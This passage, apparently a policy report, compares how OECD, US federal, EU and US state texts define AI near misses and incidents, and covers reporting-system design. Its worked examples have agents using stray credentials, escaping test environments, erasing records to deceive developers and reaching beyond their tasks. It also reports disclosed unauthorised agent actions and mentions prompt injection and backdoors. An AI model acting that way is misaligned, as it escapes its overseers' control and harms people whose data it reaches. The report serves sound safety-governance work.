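# Defining near-miss safety incidents for shared AI incident reporting

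## What a near miss is and why AI developers would share them

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants collect reports of near misses because serious accidents are too rare and too harmful to be the only source of lessons. The main US system for reporting them in aviation has run for half a century, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Since about 2020, researchers have proposed that companies developing AI share reports of their near misses with one another and with governments. This only works if the companies define a near miss the same way. If one company logs every request that its security software blocks, and another logs only the events that alarmed its engineers, nobody can compare their reports.

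### The basic terms

Two examples help to define the terms. In a hospital, a nurse prepares the wrong drug and a colleague catches the mistake before the patient gets it. At an AI company, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software) tries to connect to a computer outside its permitted environment. A gateway, the checkpoint that all the agent's network traffic must pass through, blocks the request.

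| Term | Meaning | In the hospital | At the AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition that could lead to harm, whether or not anything has happened yet | Two drugs with similar labels stand side by side on a shelf | The agent has tools that could open an outside connection |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not, because a safeguard or chance stopped it | The nurse prepares the wrong drug; the colleague catches it | The agent tries to connect; the gateway blocks it |
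| Precursor | An event that forms part of a known path to a serious accident | The wrong drug is in the syringe, one step from the patient | The agent makes the attempt, the first step of an intrusion |
| Incident | An event that meets a stated reporting definition | Hospital rules require staff to report any wrong preparation | Company rules require staff to report any such attempt |
| Surrogate event | A frequent, observable event that people count in place of a rare outcome, because they think both share causes | Wrong preparations that staff catch, per 1,000 doses | Blocked connections, per 1,000 agent runs |

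These labels overlap. The wrong drug in the syringe is a near miss because it caused no harm, and a precursor because giving a patient the wrong drug is a known cause of death. Whether it is also an incident depends on how the hospital's rules define the term, which has no fixed meaning.

An event can be a near miss for one harm even if it caused another. Drollette's *Introduction* (2023) to a special issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* counts the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident as a near miss. Three reactor cores melted, but with worse luck the water in a spent fuel pool could have boiled away and the fuel could have caught fire, releasing more radiation than the cores did.

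### Safeguard or chance

Suppose that no colleague checks the syringe, and the patient escapes harm only because the surgeon has postponed the operation for an unrelated reason. Or suppose that an engineer has misconfigured the gateway, so that the agent's request goes through, but the computer at the other end happens to be switched off. As before, no harm results, but this time because of luck rather than a working defence.

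In a near miss, something goes wrong but a safeguard or chance prevents harm. If it was chance, no safeguard was left, and the same sequence of events could end in an injury or an intrusion another time. Readers most need to know what prevented the harm and whether any other safeguard remained, and a report that records only "no harm" omits both.

The line between a safeguard and luck is not always clear. A reasonable test is whether the same thing would stop the same event next time. A required check of every syringe is a safeguard, but it is closer to luck when a colleague happens to walk past and notice the label, or when an engineer happens to read the agent's logs on a Sunday.

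Researchers who study how people react to near misses often use the term more narrowly. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) limit it to "chance-dependent good outcomes" and note that others have applied it to last-minute rescues. Their findings therefore apply most directly to the switched-off computer and less directly to the gateway that worked.

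### What a clean record can rule out

A company whose systems have never caused serious harm still has reason to study near misses, because a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Let p be the unknown probability that one deployment causes a given harm. If the deployments are independent and p is the same for each, the probability of n harmless deployments in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

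(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At any higher rate, the clean record would have been less than 5% likely.

With 100 harmless deployments, the exact bound is 2.95%, so the company cannot exclude a harm rate of about one deployment in 34. If the true rate were 1%, all 100 deployments would still be harmless 37% of the time. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 harmless deployments, and to lower it to one in a million, about three million.

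AI systems fit both assumptions poorly. A hundred runs of the same model on similar tasks may all avoid the one condition that triggers a fault, in which case they provide far less evidence than a hundred independent trials. When the company releases a new model, or gives an existing one new tools, the earlier deployments are no longer comparable and the count more or less starts again. In both cases the uncertainty is wider than 3/n.

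Near misses happen more often than harms, so a company that counts them can detect a change in risk sooner. Assume, for illustration, that an agent tries to reach an outside system in one run out of 100, that the gateway fails to stop one attempt in 100, and that every attempt that gets through does harm. Harm then occurs once in 10,000 runs. Suppose a model update triples the rate of attempts. Over 1,000 runs, the expected number of attempts rises from 10 to 30, which engineers would notice, while the expected number of harms rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The most likely result is no harm either before the update (a 90% chance) or after it (74%), so a company that counted only harms would probably learn nothing.

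The method fails when the gateway gets worse. In the same example, if the model stays the same but the gateway misses one attempt in ten instead of one in 100, the harm rate rises tenfold, while blocked attempts per 1,000 runs fall from 9.9 to 9. Anyone watching only that count would see a slight improvement. The count also doesn't measure the risk of harm by other routes, such as an employee's stolen password.

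A surrogate event is worth counting only to the extent that it shares causes with the harm. Industrial safety specialists have argued over that condition since the 1930s, when Herbert Heinrich proposed a fixed ratio between serious injuries and lesser accidents. University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) describes how airline safety analysts look for runway approaches that are too fast or badly aligned. Such approaches can lead directly to landing accidents. For most AI harms, nobody has yet shown such a clear link between a surrogate event and the harm.

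Tinsley writes in the same *Bulletin* issue that near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters. That is a good reason to look at them, but the share of near misses that lead to disaster could still be tiny.

### How people misread near misses

Collecting near misses does little good if readers feel safer as a result, and a series of experiments suggests that many do. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, first asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in mission success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one, even though luck had prevented a failure, and rated both significantly differently from the manager whose mission failed.

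The second set of studies looked at what people do after a near miss. Participants ran a simulated rover day by day, with estimates of the damage its wheels might suffer. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same failure data but gave only one group a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group made the riskier choice more often because the situation felt less dangerous to them.

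Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggested that people's sense of danger had dropped, although they had not necessarily revised the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley also considered whether people were being rational, since a mission's survival is some evidence for a slightly lower chance of failure. But one lucky escape would not justify much of a revision, because with n = 1 the calculation above gives an upper bound of 95% on the probability of failure.

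Expertise does not seem to change this habit. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) extended the work to storms. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* later reported that specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters behaved much like the general public. In both groups, people who had been through a near miss chose less insurance, sometimes none, and were less willing to evacuate.

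People respond to a near miss differently depending on how it looks to them. In a later hurricane experiment, described in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), participants who were told about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to take protective measures than those who were told nothing or who were told about a near miss with salient negative details. Their general willingness to take risks had not changed, but they had become more optimistic. In an account published by PreventionWeb, Robin Dillon calls the reassuring kind "resilient" near misses and the alarming kind "vulnerable" ones, and stresses that people can interpret almost any near miss either way.

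These studies mostly used scenarios and games, and none of the participants was reading an AI company's logs. Still, the results suggest that a report containing only "The agent attempted an outside connection; the gateway blocked it; no impact" could lead readers to conclude that the system is safe. That conclusion is harder to draw if the report also includes what the agent could have reached and what stood between it and the target.

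NASA staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency's safety climate was poor, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), which describes business professor Peter Madsen's study of in-flight anomalies from two decades of unmanned missions. A drop in reports can therefore mean either that systems are safer or that people have stopped reporting.

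### Where the proposal for AI came from

Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues gathered the early proposals in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The fullest is in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Brundage and colleagues (2020). The paper defines AI incidents as undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system "that causes or could cause harm", which includes near misses. It asks developers to publish case studies, and suggests that a neutral third party collect and anonymise the private ones under non-disclosure agreements. A year later, Arnold and Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, urged the US government to help companies share information about "AI accidents and near misses". They proposed aviation's accident database and cybersecurity's information-sharing centres as models.

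According to the Berkman Klein Center's *What experts can learn tracking AI harms* (2026), the public AI Incident Database indexes both harms and potential or near harms, and volunteers and contractors first built it from publicly available information. That early method limited its coverage of near misses, because when an agent's request fails at a company's own gateway, there is usually no victim and no press coverage, and the only record is inside the company.

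The computer scientist Kris Shrishak's central complaint in "How to deal with an AI near-miss", a 2023 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was that catalogues that rely on media reports do not prevent incidents. He argued that AI developers could instead follow the example of aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting. In one of his examples, navigation apps directed drivers towards the 2017 California wildfires. The apps selected uncrowded roads, and the roads near the fires were empty because everyone had fled.

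He wanted reporting to be voluntary, confidential and simple, and to bring limited immunity from fines. He argued that it should be voluntary because reporting takes time and effort, and because the system exists to catch what a mandatory system for serious incidents would miss. The weakness is that a company may well not report if it loses nothing by staying silent, and he himself thought that privately run databases lacked the regulatory backing to give companies a reason to report.

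One company can learn from another's near miss because the same causes are often present at both. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, a pilot recalls clipping the corner of a restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of the controller's message. The pilot heard a clearance to enter, but the controller had said to stay out. No harm resulted, but the same wording and overlapping transmissions could mislead any other pilot in worse conditions. AI developers likewise train similar models with similar methods and give their agents similar tools, so a way past one company's gateway may well work against another's.

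Pooling reports also helps when near misses are rare. Suppose that each of five developers can expect a certain kind of near miss once every five years. Any one of them has an 82% chance of seeing none in a given year, and could easily dismiss a single case as a fluke. Together they have a 63% chance of seeing at least one that year, and can expect five cases to compare over five years.

Brundage and colleagues pointed out that the company that shares an incident bears the damage to its reputation, while everyone who reads the report benefits. Some details are also dangerous to circulate, and Stein-Perlman and colleagues warn against sharing security threats before anyone has fixed them.

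A 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues found broad support in principle for reporting near misses. Of 51 respondents, 76% strongly agreed and another 20% somewhat agreed that leading AI developers should report accidents and near misses to the appropriate state actors and to one another. Stein-Perlman and colleagues adopted this recommendation in their list for developers, but added in a footnote that they were not sure which incidents developers should report, how, or to whom.

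## How AI guidance and law define near misses

By late 2026, developers deciding which events to report had five main texts to go by: the OECD's definitions, US federal guidance, the EU AI Act with its code of practice, and state laws in California and New York. Only the OECD's definitions and the federal guidance cover near misses in general. The EU's law applies once harm has happened. California and New York also require harm in three of their four categories of reportable incidents, and the fourth is narrow.

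Part of the difference comes from purpose. Slides from a US government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a government body about a qualifying event. Legislators who penalise companies for failing to report have reason to set a high threshold, while people who want to learn from events would prefer a low one. However, the choice of threshold is separate from the choice of whether to require reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven features on which reporting systems differ, including how far a risk has materialised and, as a separate feature, how the system enforces reporting. A government could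 make near-miss reports compulsory, or keep reports of deaths voluntary.

### The OECD puts near misses under hazards

The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that drafts common policy standards. Experts and policymakers deliberated over its definitions for more than 18 months, according to *Name it to tame it*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site.

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which an AI system's "development, use or malfunction" causes one of these harms, directly or indirectly:

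- injury or other harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition of an AI hazard is almost identical, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Perset and Aranda add that near misses are events that could have led to an incident and therefore count as hazards.

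An OECD hazard can be a condition as well as an event, since Perset and Aranda include elements of a system's design, training and operating context. A password left in a shared file is a hazard, and so is an agent's failed attempt to use it. This makes hazard counts hard to compare. Engineers can count failed attempts, but a badly configured server might be one hazard or a thousand, depending on whether they count the server or the agents that could reach it. An earlier OECD stocktaking included a figure on the differences between incidents, hazards and "near misses", but the 2024 definitions merged hazards and near misses.

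"Plausibly" is a low threshold with no number attached. Suppose a gateway blocks an agent's request. One analyst might conclude that the request could not have done harm because the gateway was working, while another might ask what would have happened if the gateway had failed. Perset and Aranda's remark on near misses supports the second analyst's approach, because something must have stopped every near miss.

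Perset and Aranda also define harm broadly. They include financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation, so an agent that deletes its own developer's files has probably caused an incident. A narrower category, the serious AI hazard, covers events that could plausibly lead to a death, serious damage or a disaster. This is closer to what developers would want to share, but users of the category must judge how bad the harm could have been and how plausible it was. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious.

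A year later, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, turned the definitions into a reporting form. They started with 88 criteria from four existing resources and kept 29, of which seven are mandatory. The form covers both incidents and hazards, and they wanted anyone to be able to use it. It standardises what goes into a report but does not determine which near misses should be reported. At the time, the OECD's monitor took its cases from reputable news outlets, so it would have missed a request blocked inside a company.

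### The US agencies define near misses by loss of control

On 16 October 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The guidance calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, a term that a recent executive order requires in official communications, as ExecutiveGov reports.

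NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices and defines two kinds of event. In a control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those policies, controls or measures "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight". A control near-miss is an occurrence that "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

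Neither definition requires harm. If an agent escapes its test environment, looks around an empty server and stops without causing harm, that is a control incident, though in the ordinary sense it is only a near miss. A control near-miss happens one step earlier, when the agent almost escapes. A US official and someone trained on the OECD's definitions could therefore use "near miss" to mean different stages of the same sequence of events.

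NIST was working with a harm-based definition five months earlier. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides for a May workshop, divided incidents into attacks on AI systems and "AI-induced incidents", in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "caused harm". The October guidance dropped the harm requirement for agents that act outside their instructions.

#### "Significant"

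The definitions section of the guidance does not define "significant". The agencies note that the severity of a control incident depends on what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, and they list severity scores as an area for future work.

"Significant" could refer to the action itself, such as switching off a monitor, or to its consequences. The first reading is more likely, because the word describes what the agent does, and the agencies add that the event need not affect an external party. A company that judged significance by consequences could dismiss nearly every blocked attempt as insignificant.

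The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, so two developers could both follow this advice and still log different events.

#### "Uninstructed"

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take it. Engineers can often check this by comparing the agent's instructions with its logs, without working out why the agent acted.

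Vague instructions make the comparison harder. If an engineer tells an agent to get a program working "whatever it takes", much unwelcome behaviour is arguably within the task. The agencies recommend that operators state each task's scope and limits, which helps with classification as well as safety. Stray text also causes difficulty, as when an agent finds an old note in which an employee told colleagues to use the administrator's password. The employee was not an attacker but was not instructing the agent either, so on a literal reading, an agent that follows the note acts without instruction.

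#### "Reasonably foreseeable or imminent"

Either condition is enough. A risk is imminent if the control incident was about to happen. It is reasonably foreseeable, in the usual legal sense, if a sensible person who knew the circumstances would have expected that the incident might happen.

The agencies quote the US definition of a cybersecurity incident for comparison. It refers to events that "imminently" jeopardise a system and to "imminent" threats of a violation. The agencies go further by including foreseeable risks, but it is unclear how much further, because they also tell companies to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Anyone who takes that literally could foresee a control incident from almost any flaw within an agent's reach. The word "occurrence" suggests that something must have happened, but an engineer's discovery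 of the flaw might also count.

The answer can also depend on how many events a company considers at once. Suppose a gateway misses one attempt in 100. A company that considers a single blocked attempt may call the 1% risk that it would have got through remote. But if agents make 200 independent attempts in a month, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The definition allows either approach, so a company that judges attempts one by one might log no near misses that month, while one that judges the month as a whole might log all 200.

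#### Why attackers' actions do not count

Attackers can plant instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read, which is called prompt injection. They can also build a hidden trigger, or backdoor, into the model. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so neither attack can be the primary cause of a control incident.

The reason is that the AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident, while in a cybersecurity incident someone attacks a system or its information. Companies already have procedures for attacks, among which Raunak and Cihon's slides listed prompt injection. In the National Law Review's summary, the question is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. If companies counted the two kinds of event together, a rise in reports could mean either that agents had become harder to control or that attacks had become more frequent.

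An executive at Mitiga, a security company, argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this exclusion creates a blind spot for organisations affected by an agent's actions. He sells security services, but the point is fair, since an organisation whose records an agent has copied needs to know about it whoever gave the order. The cause may also be unknown when a report is due. If an agent reads a thousand web pages before it misbehaves, engineers may need weeks to establish whether any page contained hidden instructions. A common list could avoid this problem by including both kinds of event and recording the suspected cause in a separate field.

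#### What the agencies ask companies to report

Companies should first meet any legal reporting duties, including those to CISA. The agencies then ask them to voluntarily share information on control incidents and near misses with NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. According to the National Law Review, these reports should focus on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, not only on which systems the agent compromised. Companies should also notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

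The practices on evidence also matter for near misses, because the main trace of many blocked attempts is a rejected tool call (an agent's request to use a piece of software). Companies should keep rejected actions and tool calls to the extent that an investigation needs them.

The National Law Review expects the guidance to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct and the two definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. That would give companies a reason to adopt the definitions, but might also make some reluctant to write "near-miss" in a log that a court could read.

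The federal terms may change again. NIST announced the report of its May workshop on 2 November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to revise the agency's general incident-response guidance, possibly with a part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions "that may cause harm". If NIST keeps that wording, it will have a harm-based test for AI incidents generally and a control-based test for agents.

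### EU law applies after harm

Under the AI Act, an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" is serious if it results, directly or indirectly, in one of four outcomes, which *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* sets beside the OECD's terms:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
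- serious harm to property or the environment

An event is a serious incident only if one of these outcomes has happened. A close call with a power grid therefore doesn't qualify, and a disruption that engineers can reverse qualifies only if it leads to one of the other outcomes.

Of the outcomes in the definition, the one covering fundamental rights can most easily occur without injury or damage. If an agent opens strangers' medical records, it may infringe their data protection rights even if nobody uses the information. But an infringement must have occurred. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion.

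Two separate duties in the EU AI Act use the definition. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems already on the EU market to report serious incidents to the authorities. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and amendments in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 55 applies more directly to frontier developers. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 expressly excludes the Article 55 duty, so its clarifications do not settle what a developer of general-purpose models must report.

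The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills some of that gap. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation, signatories must send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause.

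ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the code requires signatories to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure if their model caused it or if there is reasonable suspicion that it did. The disruption itself must have occurred, even if its cause is uncertain, so this rule does not cover near misses.

Near misses do have a minor role in the code. When signatories report a serious incident, they should include related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses. An AI Office official might therefore learn about an agent's 40 failed attempts only after it had succeeded. A near miss can also be a reason for a signatory to reassess its safety framework.

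The Act addresses possible harm in Recital 110, part of its explanatory preamble, which describes the systemic risks of general-purpose models as including "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". The US agencies use nearly the same phrase for near misses. In the Act, the phrase concerns risks that companies should assess in advance, and it is not part of the definition of a serious incident.

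### California and New York make one exception for risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law has four categories:

- **Stolen or altered weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
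- **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Increased risk alone is enough only for the deception category. The other three require harm to people or a catastrophe. For example, the theft of a model's weights does not qualify under the stolen-weights category until someone is hurt.

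The deception category also has a high threshold. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, including help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the developer's control. A model that lies to its developer about a failed test has not obviously made such an incident more likely. The category also excludes deception during evaluations designed to elicit it, which avoids penalising developers for testing for deception.

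Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already qualify as incidents, so it does not extend reporting to near misses. California considered the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to be below its reporting threshold.

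New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, began with a broader definition. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered several kinds of event and required only that they give "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". These included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls.

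Before the law took effect, New York amended it to follow California's closely. The amended act uses California's term, "critical safety incident", and essentially the same four categories, but it generally requires reports within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. Developers benefit from having one definition for both states. However, the amendment removed the only broad provision for near misses in a US state law before any company had to file a report under it.

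### The texts compared

The OECD's "hazard" and the federal "control near-miss" are the categories relevant to near misses. The EU and the two states have no separate category for near misses, so the table uses their definitions of an incident.

| Question | OECD hazard | US control near-miss | EU serious incident | California and New York critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely did the harm have to be? | Plausible | A control incident, harmful or not, was reasonably foreseeable or imminent | It must have happened | It must have happened, except for deception that materially increases catastrophic risk |
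| Does an attempt count if a safeguard stopped it? | Yes, if it could have led to a listed harm | Yes, if the risk was foreseeable or imminent | No | Only under the deception category |
| Do training and testing count? | Yes | Yes, they are the main focus | Not under Article 73, which covers systems on the market | Yes, except for tests designed to elicit deception |
| Do attacker-caused events count? | Yes, misuse is included | No | Yes, if one of the four outcomes follows | Yes, if the required harm follows |
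| Must the event affect anyone outside the company? | No | No | Not expressly, but one of the four outcomes must follow | Not expressly, but three categories require harm |
| Who decides? | Whoever classifies the event | The company, using its own criteria | The provider first, then the authorities | The developer first, then the state |

The answer to the fifth question makes a large difference. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and says about half reached an outside party. If the article is right, a list limited to events with outside victims would have missed the other half.

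The last row may matter even more. Anyone can apply the OECD's definitions, but the federal guidance and the laws leave the first decision to the company, which is hard to avoid because only the company has the logs. Under the laws, an official can later check whether there was a death or a damaged power station, for example, but for a control near-miss the official would have to review the company's opinion of what was foreseeable.

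### One blocked login under each definition

Suppose a company tests an agent by asking it to repair a billing program. In an old file, the agent finds an access key to a database of customers' personal records. Nobody has given the agent permission to use the key. The agent tries to log in with it, and a gateway rejects the request. The agent reports the failure and continues with the repair.

Under the OECD's definitions this is a hazard, specifically a near miss, because a successful login could plausibly have led to a violation of the customers' rights. If the key had opened an empty test server, the event would probably not qualify. Classifying it therefore requires knowing what was behind the gateway, which the gateway's own log may not include.

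The text of the federal guidance could support three classifications of the blocked login. Most engineers would probably call it a control near-miss, because the agent acted without instruction and only the gateway kept it from going beyond its task. If the company had told the agent never to use credentials it finds, however, the attempt itself broke an explicit policy and could be a complete control incident even though the login failed. An engineer might also argue that there is nothing to log, because the gateway has never missed such a request and so no control incident was reasonably foreseeable.

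The EU does not require a report, because none of the four outcomes occurred. California and New York do not require one either, because nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive its developer.

Small changes to the story alter these answers.

| What happens | OECD | US federal guidance | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway blocks the login | Hazard | Near-miss, perhaps an incident | No report | No report |
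| No gateway, but the key has expired | Hazard | Near-miss, perhaps an incident | No report | No report |
| An attacker's hidden text told the agent to use the key | Hazard | Outside the control definitions | No report | No report |
| The gateway blocks the login, and the agent erases the record | Hazard | Incident | No report | Possible report, if catastrophic risk has materially increased |
| The login works, and the agent reads the records | Probably an incident | Incident | Possible report, if the agent infringed fundamental rights | No report without injury or catastrophic harm |

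The expired key is the most worrying of the harmless versions because no safeguard protected the records from the agent. Yet it is classified the same way as the blocked login under every text. None of the definitions distinguishes harm prevented by a safeguard from harm avoided by luck, so a report would have to record that difference in another field.

The OECD's approach and the US federal one differ in the case with the attacker. The agent takes the same action and the gateway rejects the same request, but the US agencies treat it as a security matter. Another developer whose agents read the same kind of files would want to hear about it however it was classified.

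The state laws first become relevant when the agent erases the record. Whether the developer must report then depends on whether the deception shows a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. Hiding a failed login to a billing database probably doesn't show such a risk, but hiding a failed attempt to copy the model's own weights might, because the deception would conceal a step towards escape.

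Federal and state treatment differs most if the login works. The US agencies would call it an incident, but California and New York would not require a report, even though the agent had read thousands of people's records. Separate data breach laws might still apply.

Gathering evidence is another difficulty. The agencies recommend that companies monitor the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network. The TechRadar article notes that this list omits identity systems, which record who used which key or token. When a credential is misused, those records are among the best evidence, partly because the agent does not write them.

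### Which countries cover near misses

A comparative study suggests that few countries have settled arrangements for reporting AI risk incidents and sharing near misses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements on the indicator "Risk incident reporting and near-miss sharing mechanisms". The World Internet Conference is based in China, and researchers in Beijing led the writing, with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge.

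The executive summary does not name the seven or fewer countries. The indicator also combines serious harm and near misses, so a country might do well on it by requiring reports of serious harm, with little provision for near misses. The number of countries with rules on near misses could therefore be lower than seven. The study's glossary defines an AI incident by its consequences, such as injury, disruption or loss, much as the OECD does.

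The cutoff date excludes the US guidance from October. Of the jurisdictions compared above, only the US federal government has defined a near miss for AI agents, and companies do not have to follow its definition. The EU's code mentions near misses but does not require companies to report a near miss by itself, and the laws of California and New York cover near misses only when a model deceives its developer.

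## Where reports go and what protects the company that sends them

Once a company has classified an event as a near miss, it has to decide whom to tell. The report can go to a regulator, to a public body with no power to punish, to an industry association or to a group of rivals. The choice affects how frank the report is, because engineers will write more guardedly if they expect a fine.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, distinguishes learning, which means finding out why something went wrong so that others can avoid it, from accountability, which means making whoever was responsible fix the problem or pay for it. One system can in theory do both, but Wei and Heim found that few do, because people who fear a penalty hold back details that others need. They suggest running separate systems, such as a voluntary exchange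 on the aviation model for learning and a public complaints channel that can lead to audits for accountability.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim use seven features to describe any reporting system. The table applies them to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the main US programme for near misses in aviation, and to California's SB 53.

| Feature | Options | ASRS | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
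| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims and others report to companies, regulators or other bodies | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers report to NASA | Developers and members of the public report to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and security |
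| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Hazards and near misses | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, and NASA then removes names | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audits or regulatory action | Safety alerts and a public database | Anonymised annual summaries, with fines for developers that fail to report |

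Risk develops in stages. A misconfigured gateway is a hazard. It becomes a "situation" when engineers let an agent work behind it. If the agent gets through but the target computer is switched off, that is a near miss. If the agent copies a customer's files, that is a harm event. Wei and Heim call hazards and situations "issues", and near misses and harm events "incidents". The blocked login discussed earlier would therefore be an incident under their definitions, a hazard under the OECD's and probably a control near-miss under the US agencies'.

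### What nine industries do with near misses

Wei and Heim looked at reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Governments generally require these industries to report severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries. Near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary, although the reports often go to the same system as reports of harm. Researchers agree that nobody should punish people for reporting their own near misses, since those incidents caused no harm.

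In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful incidents. Both figures depend on what hospital staff thought worth recording, so AI developers cannot assume the same ratios.

Vague thresholds helped companies avoid reporting. When US carmakers had to hand over documents about safety defects under unclear rules, some denied that the defects existed or that they concerned safety. One of these carmakers later recalled its cars for the same defects. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An AI developer could use a vague near-miss definition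 in the same way, by arguing that its gateway would have prevented the harm in any case.

### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

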